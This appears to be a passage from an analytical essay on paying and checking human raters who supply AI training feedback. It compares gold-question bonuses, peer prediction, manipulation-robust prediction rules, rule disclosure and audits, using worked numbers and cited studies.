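Paying raters by the hour removes the incentive to skim but doesn't reward careful reading. A company worried about slow work may then set time targets, which led some of Mercor's workers to hide their hours. Lowering targets can help. When MedTech halved its quota of AI queries, the queries it lost were mostly filler.

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also titled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) that companies rely too much on money. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who were promised a reward went on to spend less of their free time drawing than children who got no reward or a surprise one, and their drawings were slightly worse. Santy and colleagues think that pay and control similarly weaken people's interest in the work on rating platforms,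 so the platforms add more of both, and people look for shortcuts such as chatbots.

They would rather make the work worth doing for its own sake, and use rewards sparingly. Their best example is the ESP Game of 2004, whose players labelled images for fun. The game produced millions of labels and helped Google build its image search.

But those children liked drawing before anybody offered them a reward. Most raters do the work for money, and few people would compare 200 answers about tax forms unpaid, so raters have little interest in the task for pay to undermine. Santy and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which higher pay went with better work. They also know of no game that has kept supplying machine-learning data over the long term, and they acknowledge that games may attract some groups more than others.

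Unpaid contributors can also stop cooperating. Users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, altered or deleted their posts to hinder AI training when they felt others were profiting from their work.

The argument applies better to experts than to people doing routine comparisons. A doctor who enjoys catching a model's mistakes may well stop caring if software docks her pay whenever she pauses to think. For routine work, paying people for enough time to read is a safer investment than turning the task into a game.

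### Bonuses for gold questions

A company can also pay for accuracy on gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who chooses how hard to work and gets a bonus if she passes a test. More gold questions make the test more accurate, but they also make it safer for her to do only just enough to pass.

Suppose the bonus is $10, the pass mark is 80%, and she is thinking of letting her accuracy slip from 90% to 85%.

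| Gold questions | Chance of passing at 90% accuracy | Chance of passing at 85% accuracy | Average loss from slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 83% | $1.27 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 93% | $0.66 |
| 400 | Almost 100% | 99.7% | $0.03 |

With 400 questions, luck hardly matters, so a rater can aim a little above the pass mark with almost no risk of failing. The company could raise the mark to 90%, but then a rater who really is 90% accurate would fail nearly half the time.

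A bonus proportional to the score avoids this. If she earns 10 cents for each percentage point, slipping by five points costs her 50 cents on average, however many gold questions there are. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far each scheme falls short of what the company could achieve if it saw her effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts that shortfall to about a quarter with a proportional bonus, but only to a little under half with a pass mark. The proofs apply to large numbers of checks, and neither paper compares the two bonuses on real raters.

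Good gold questions have clear answers and look like ordinary tasks, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues. They find such questions by using an existing reward model to pick the pairs on which it is most confident, and suggest that experts check the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's choices matched people's for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

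The two requirements conflict to some extent, because a pair with a very clear answer may be easy to recognise as a check. The method can also pass on the reward model's biases. If the model has learned to favour length, it will be most confident when the better answer is also longer, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass the checks. A company should therefore include plenty of gold questions whose correct answer is shorter.

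The researchers tested their questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Some got gold questions disguised as part of the task, and others got explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". In each group, the researchers compared people who passed every check with people who failed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining questions was larger with the disguised gold questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters. The researchers suggest that the disguised questions also influenced behaviour more, but better sorting alone could explain the larger gap.

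### Checking opinions without an answer key

Gold questions don't work for matters of taste. An expert could recheck a rater's choices, but two careful people often disagree about which answer is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four datasets, it would take 100 to 500 rechecked choices to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one with reasonable confidence. A company that could afford this for every rater could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

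Their cheaper method shows a rater some pairs twice. Suppose she is careful on a share $\eta$ of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. Even when careful, she has no firm view on a share $\delta$ and answers those at random the second time. The chance that her two answers match is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

If $\delta$ is 10%, a rater who is always careful matches herself 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time. The formula assumes that careless raters choose at random, but a careless rater who always picks the longer answer matches herself every time.

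*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check feedback from ordinary users, whom a company can't train or dismiss. The company shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This should reduce the influence of random clicking, but it could also reduce the influence of people with unusual needs, such as those who find the weaker model's simpler language easier to read.

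### Peer prediction

A bonus for agreement encourages raters to hide minority opinions. *Peer prediction* is meant to avoid this by paying a rater according to how well her report predicts a colleague's report.

Suppose two raters separately check the same answer for mistakes. The company knows from past work that when one careful rater finds a mistake, the other also finds one 40% of the time, compared with 10% when the first finds none. The scheme has three steps.

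1. The first rater reports "mistake" or "no mistake".
2. The company turns her report into a forecast of what the second rater will say. "Mistake" becomes a 40% chance that the second rater reports a mistake, and "no mistake" becomes a 10% chance.
3. The second rater reports, and the company pays the first rater

$$\$1 \times \left(1-(\text{outcome}-\text{forecast})^2\right)$$

where the outcome is 1 if the second rater reports a mistake and 0 otherwise.

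If the first rater finds a mistake and reports it, she has a 40% chance of earning 64 cents and a 60% chance of earning 84 cents, for an average of 76 cents. The table gives her average pay in each case if the second rater is honest.

| What the first rater found | She reports "mistake" | She reports "no mistake" |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | $0.76 | $0.67 |
| No mistake | $0.82 | $0.91 |

An honest answer pays 9 cents more in both rows. With a simple $1 bonus for agreement, a rater who found a mistake would expect to earn 40 cents by reporting it and 60 cents by keeping quiet.

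However, the raters can earn even more by not reading the answers at all. If both always report "no mistake", each earns 99 cents every time. Honest raters average only 89 cents, because about one answer in seven contains a mistake, which makes the other rater's report harder to predict. A rater who tries this alone won't profit from it, but two raters can agree to do it in a group chat.

One fix is to pay two raters when their ratings of the same answer match, and deduct the same amount when their ratings of different answers match. This is related to work by Dasgupta and Ghosh that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite. Raters who always report "no mistake" match every time in both cases, so the deductions cancel the payments and they earn nothing. Honest raters match about 83% of the time on the same answer and 76% on different ones, so if each match is worth a dollar, they earn about 7 cents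 on average.

This still doesn't stop raters from coordinating on something they can see at a glance, such as length. Suppose half the answers are long, and both raters report a mistake in every long one without reading it. Their reports always match when they rate the same answer but match only half the time on different answers, so they earn 50 cents, far more than honest raters.

Peer prediction also needs the company and the raters to have similar expectations. A pharmacist who spots a subtle drug interaction may think only 10% of her colleagues would notice it. She then expects to earn 82 cents for reporting the mistake and 91 cents for hiding it, so the scheme discourages her from sharing the knowledge the company hired her for.

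*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls the need for shared expectations the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and proves that a large and varied group of participants can make up for differences in expectations. But its participants are language models, which don't trade tips as workers do. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) mentions a field study by Hussam and colleagues that rewarded people for truthful opinions of their peers' business ability. That is encouraging, but neighbours know a lot about each other's businesses, whereas two strangers rating chatbot answers may have little in common to judge by except the answers' length.

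### Models that allow for manipulation

When people game the signals a company uses, the company can measure how easily they change each one and rely less on those that are easiest to change. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Digital lenders in Kenya use records of phone use to decide how much to lend, and some borrowers change their habits to raise their limits. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it inferred about them, such as whether they had a high income.

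The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. Then they paid randomly chosen people for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They estimated that a reward of half a cent per text would lead people to send about 14 extra texts a week, while the same reward per call would lead to about one extra call. Incoming messages were harder to change than outgoing ones because they depend on other people.

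An ordinary statistical rule gives each behaviour the weight that best predicts income from people's normal habits. The researchers instead chose weights that would predict well after people had reacted. In their model, for a typical person,

$$\text{observed behaviour} = \text{normal behaviour} + \frac{\text{weight in the rule}}{\text{cost of changing the behaviour}}$$

The company can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from everyone, because people near the top in gaming ability found it about twice as easy to game the rule as people near the bottom. In the rule for income, the new method cut the weight on outgoing texts by 73% and the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%.

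The researchers then tested both kinds of rule. Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess, such as a high income, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for their earnings. The table shows how far people's payments typically were from what a perfectly informed company would have paid, across all the traits.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
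| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Allows for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, while the new rule, when shown, had an error only 9.3% higher than the hidden ordinary rule. The difference between the two visible rules is statistically significant for all traits together, but not for income alone. Phone use was also a poor guide to income to begin with, explaining only about 3% of its variation.

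Many companies keep their rules secret and refit them as behaviour changes. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting worked about as well as the new method after four rounds, but then got worse. The new method requires experiments to find out how easily people change each behaviour. A survey may be a cheap substitute. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would react to the rewards. They calculate in an online appendix that a rule based on these guesses would get about four-fifths of the improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

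This is the best field evidence for any of these remedies, but it applies only partly to raters. In Nairobi, people changed the behaviour that the rule used as input, but the researchers already knew their incomes from a survey. When a rater skims, the rating itself is wrong, and the company has no correct rating to compare it with.

A better use would be to predict which raters are careful. A company could have experts recheck a sample of work and then learn how well mouse activity, time on task and scores on gold questions predict the results. It could also pay randomly chosen groups of raters for more mouse activity or longer times to see how easily they change each signal. Mouse activity would presumably get very little weight in the prediction.

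### How much to tell people

The Kenyan experiment supports the usual argument for secrecy, which is that people can't easily game a formula they don't know. When the formula was hidden, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75% when it was shown.

But participants still changed their behaviour when they didn't know the formula, often in the wrong direction, as did drivers and warehouse workers who guessed at hidden rules. Secrecy can therefore make data worse even when nobody gains. It also favours people with the time or contacts to work out the rule. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to learn how a lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day, according to a Bloomberg report that Björkegren and colleagues cite.

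EU law will soon limit what platforms can keep secret from their workers. By December 2026, member states must require platforms to explain the main factors in their automated decisions, how much each factor matters and how workers' own behaviour affects the outcome. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulates how this might affect ride-hailing in Manhattan. In the main simulation, language models played the 500 drivers. Each was told to maximise its own income, and was either not told the platform's rules or given a plain-language explanation like the one the law requires.

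The simulated company offered idle drivers money to move to areas that needed them. Drivers declined about 80% of these offers without the rules and about 25% with them. The effect on the company depended on how it chose where to send drivers.

| How the company moves idle drivers | Daily profit, rules hidden | Daily profit, rules explained |
|---|---|---|
| To areas that have just lost passengers | $148,000 | $142,600 |
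| To areas where it forecasts demand | $151,000 | $151,300 |

In the first row, many drivers who didn't know the rules turned down money to drive to certain areas, then drove there anyway. Once they understood the offers, they accepted them, and the company had to pay for moves it had been getting for free. Its 3.7% loss therefore came from drivers cooperating more, not from gaming.

This suggests that companies shouldn't assume disclosure leads to disobedience. But we can't learn much from it about the tricks real drivers use, because the simulated drivers couldn't log off, remember earlier decisions, or create a surge together as the drivers at Reagan National did. They also answered every question about the rules correctly, which we can't expect of a tired driver who has skimmed a legal notice.

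Raters need to know how the company calculates their pay, what can get them suspended and how to appeal. Keeping this secret does little to protect the data. The company does have to hide which tasks are gold questions, but it can still tell raters that it rechecks one task in 20 and explain how it scores their work, without revealing which tasks it will recheck.

### Auditing the feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. It also makes sense for a company to find out how its raters have adapted before choosing a remedy, since it may otherwise pay to fix the wrong problem.

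A team with 200 raters could find out whether its monitoring distorts their choices as follows.

1. Pick 1,200 pairs of answers at random from the coming month's work and divide them randomly into two groups of 600.
2. Assign the first group under the usual timer and scoring. Assign the second with a note that the company will pay for the time raters take and won't score this task.
3. Have two careful readers compare the answers in every pair, without telling them which group it came from.
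4. For each group, calculate how often raters chose the longer answer and how often they agreed with the readers.

Suppose raters choose the longer answer 61% of the time under the usual rules and 52% of the time when nobody scores them. With 600 pairs in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points, so the timer and scoring are probably making raters favour longer answers. If raters also agree with the readers less often under the usual rules, the monitoring is probably making the raters' judgments worse.

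At five minutes a comparison, the readers need 200 hours, which costs $9,000 at $45 an hour. The audit is affordable because it tests the rules, not individual raters, and so needs only about six pairs per rater. That is far too few to judge anybody, and the team should promise not to try, because otherwise raters would have a reason to game the audit too. An unusual note might make people more careful for a week or two, so the team should repeat the audit a few months later.

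The company's existing records can reveal other problems. If raters have a target of 10 minutes, a cluster of logged times just under that suggests that some people stop the clock early or stretch out short tasks. But some tasks may take about that long anyway. To check, the team could change the target to 12 minutes for a random half of raters and see whether their cluster moves with it, as the cluster at MedTech moved from 200 queries to 100.

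Finally, the team can test whether ratings predict something that raters don't control. For example, it can check whether the programs raters preferred had fewer bugs a month later than the alternatives, or whether users who received the preferred explanations asked fewer follow-up questions. Return visits may mislead here, since people may return to a chatbot that flatters them. A poem or a joke may have no later result to check, so the best comparison available is with the judgments of careful readers.

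No single remedy deals with all four kinds of adaptation. The table includes two remedies discussed earlier, taking the median of people's reports and giving workers collective ownership of their data.

| Remedy | Gaming | Withholding | Task selection | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for time | Removes the reward for skimming, but may encourage slow work | Little effect | Makes long tasks worth taking | Little effect |
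| Proportional bonus for disguised gold questions | Works where answers are clear | Little effect | Can make it worse if raters choose their own tasks | Catches false answers only where the truth is known |
| Peer prediction | Fails if raters coordinate | May discourage experts from sharing rare knowledge | Little effect | Discourages it in theory, unless raters care more about the result than the pay |
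| Model that allows for manipulation | Best field evidence, but needs a trusted measure of the truth | Can't recover missing data | Helps if the company knows who avoids which tasks | Little help without a record of true opinions |
| Clear rules with hidden checks | Reduces harmful guessing, but makes known signals easier to game | May help by building trust | Shows raters which tasks pay best, for better or worse | Can show people how to exaggerate |
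| Random audits | Reveal it | Reveal gaps only if the company knows what to look for | Reveal it if the company records refusals | Reveal it only if the company varies what raters can gain |
| Median of reports | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents exaggeration about a single number |
| Collective data ownership | No effect | Removes a reason to hold back | No effect | No effect |
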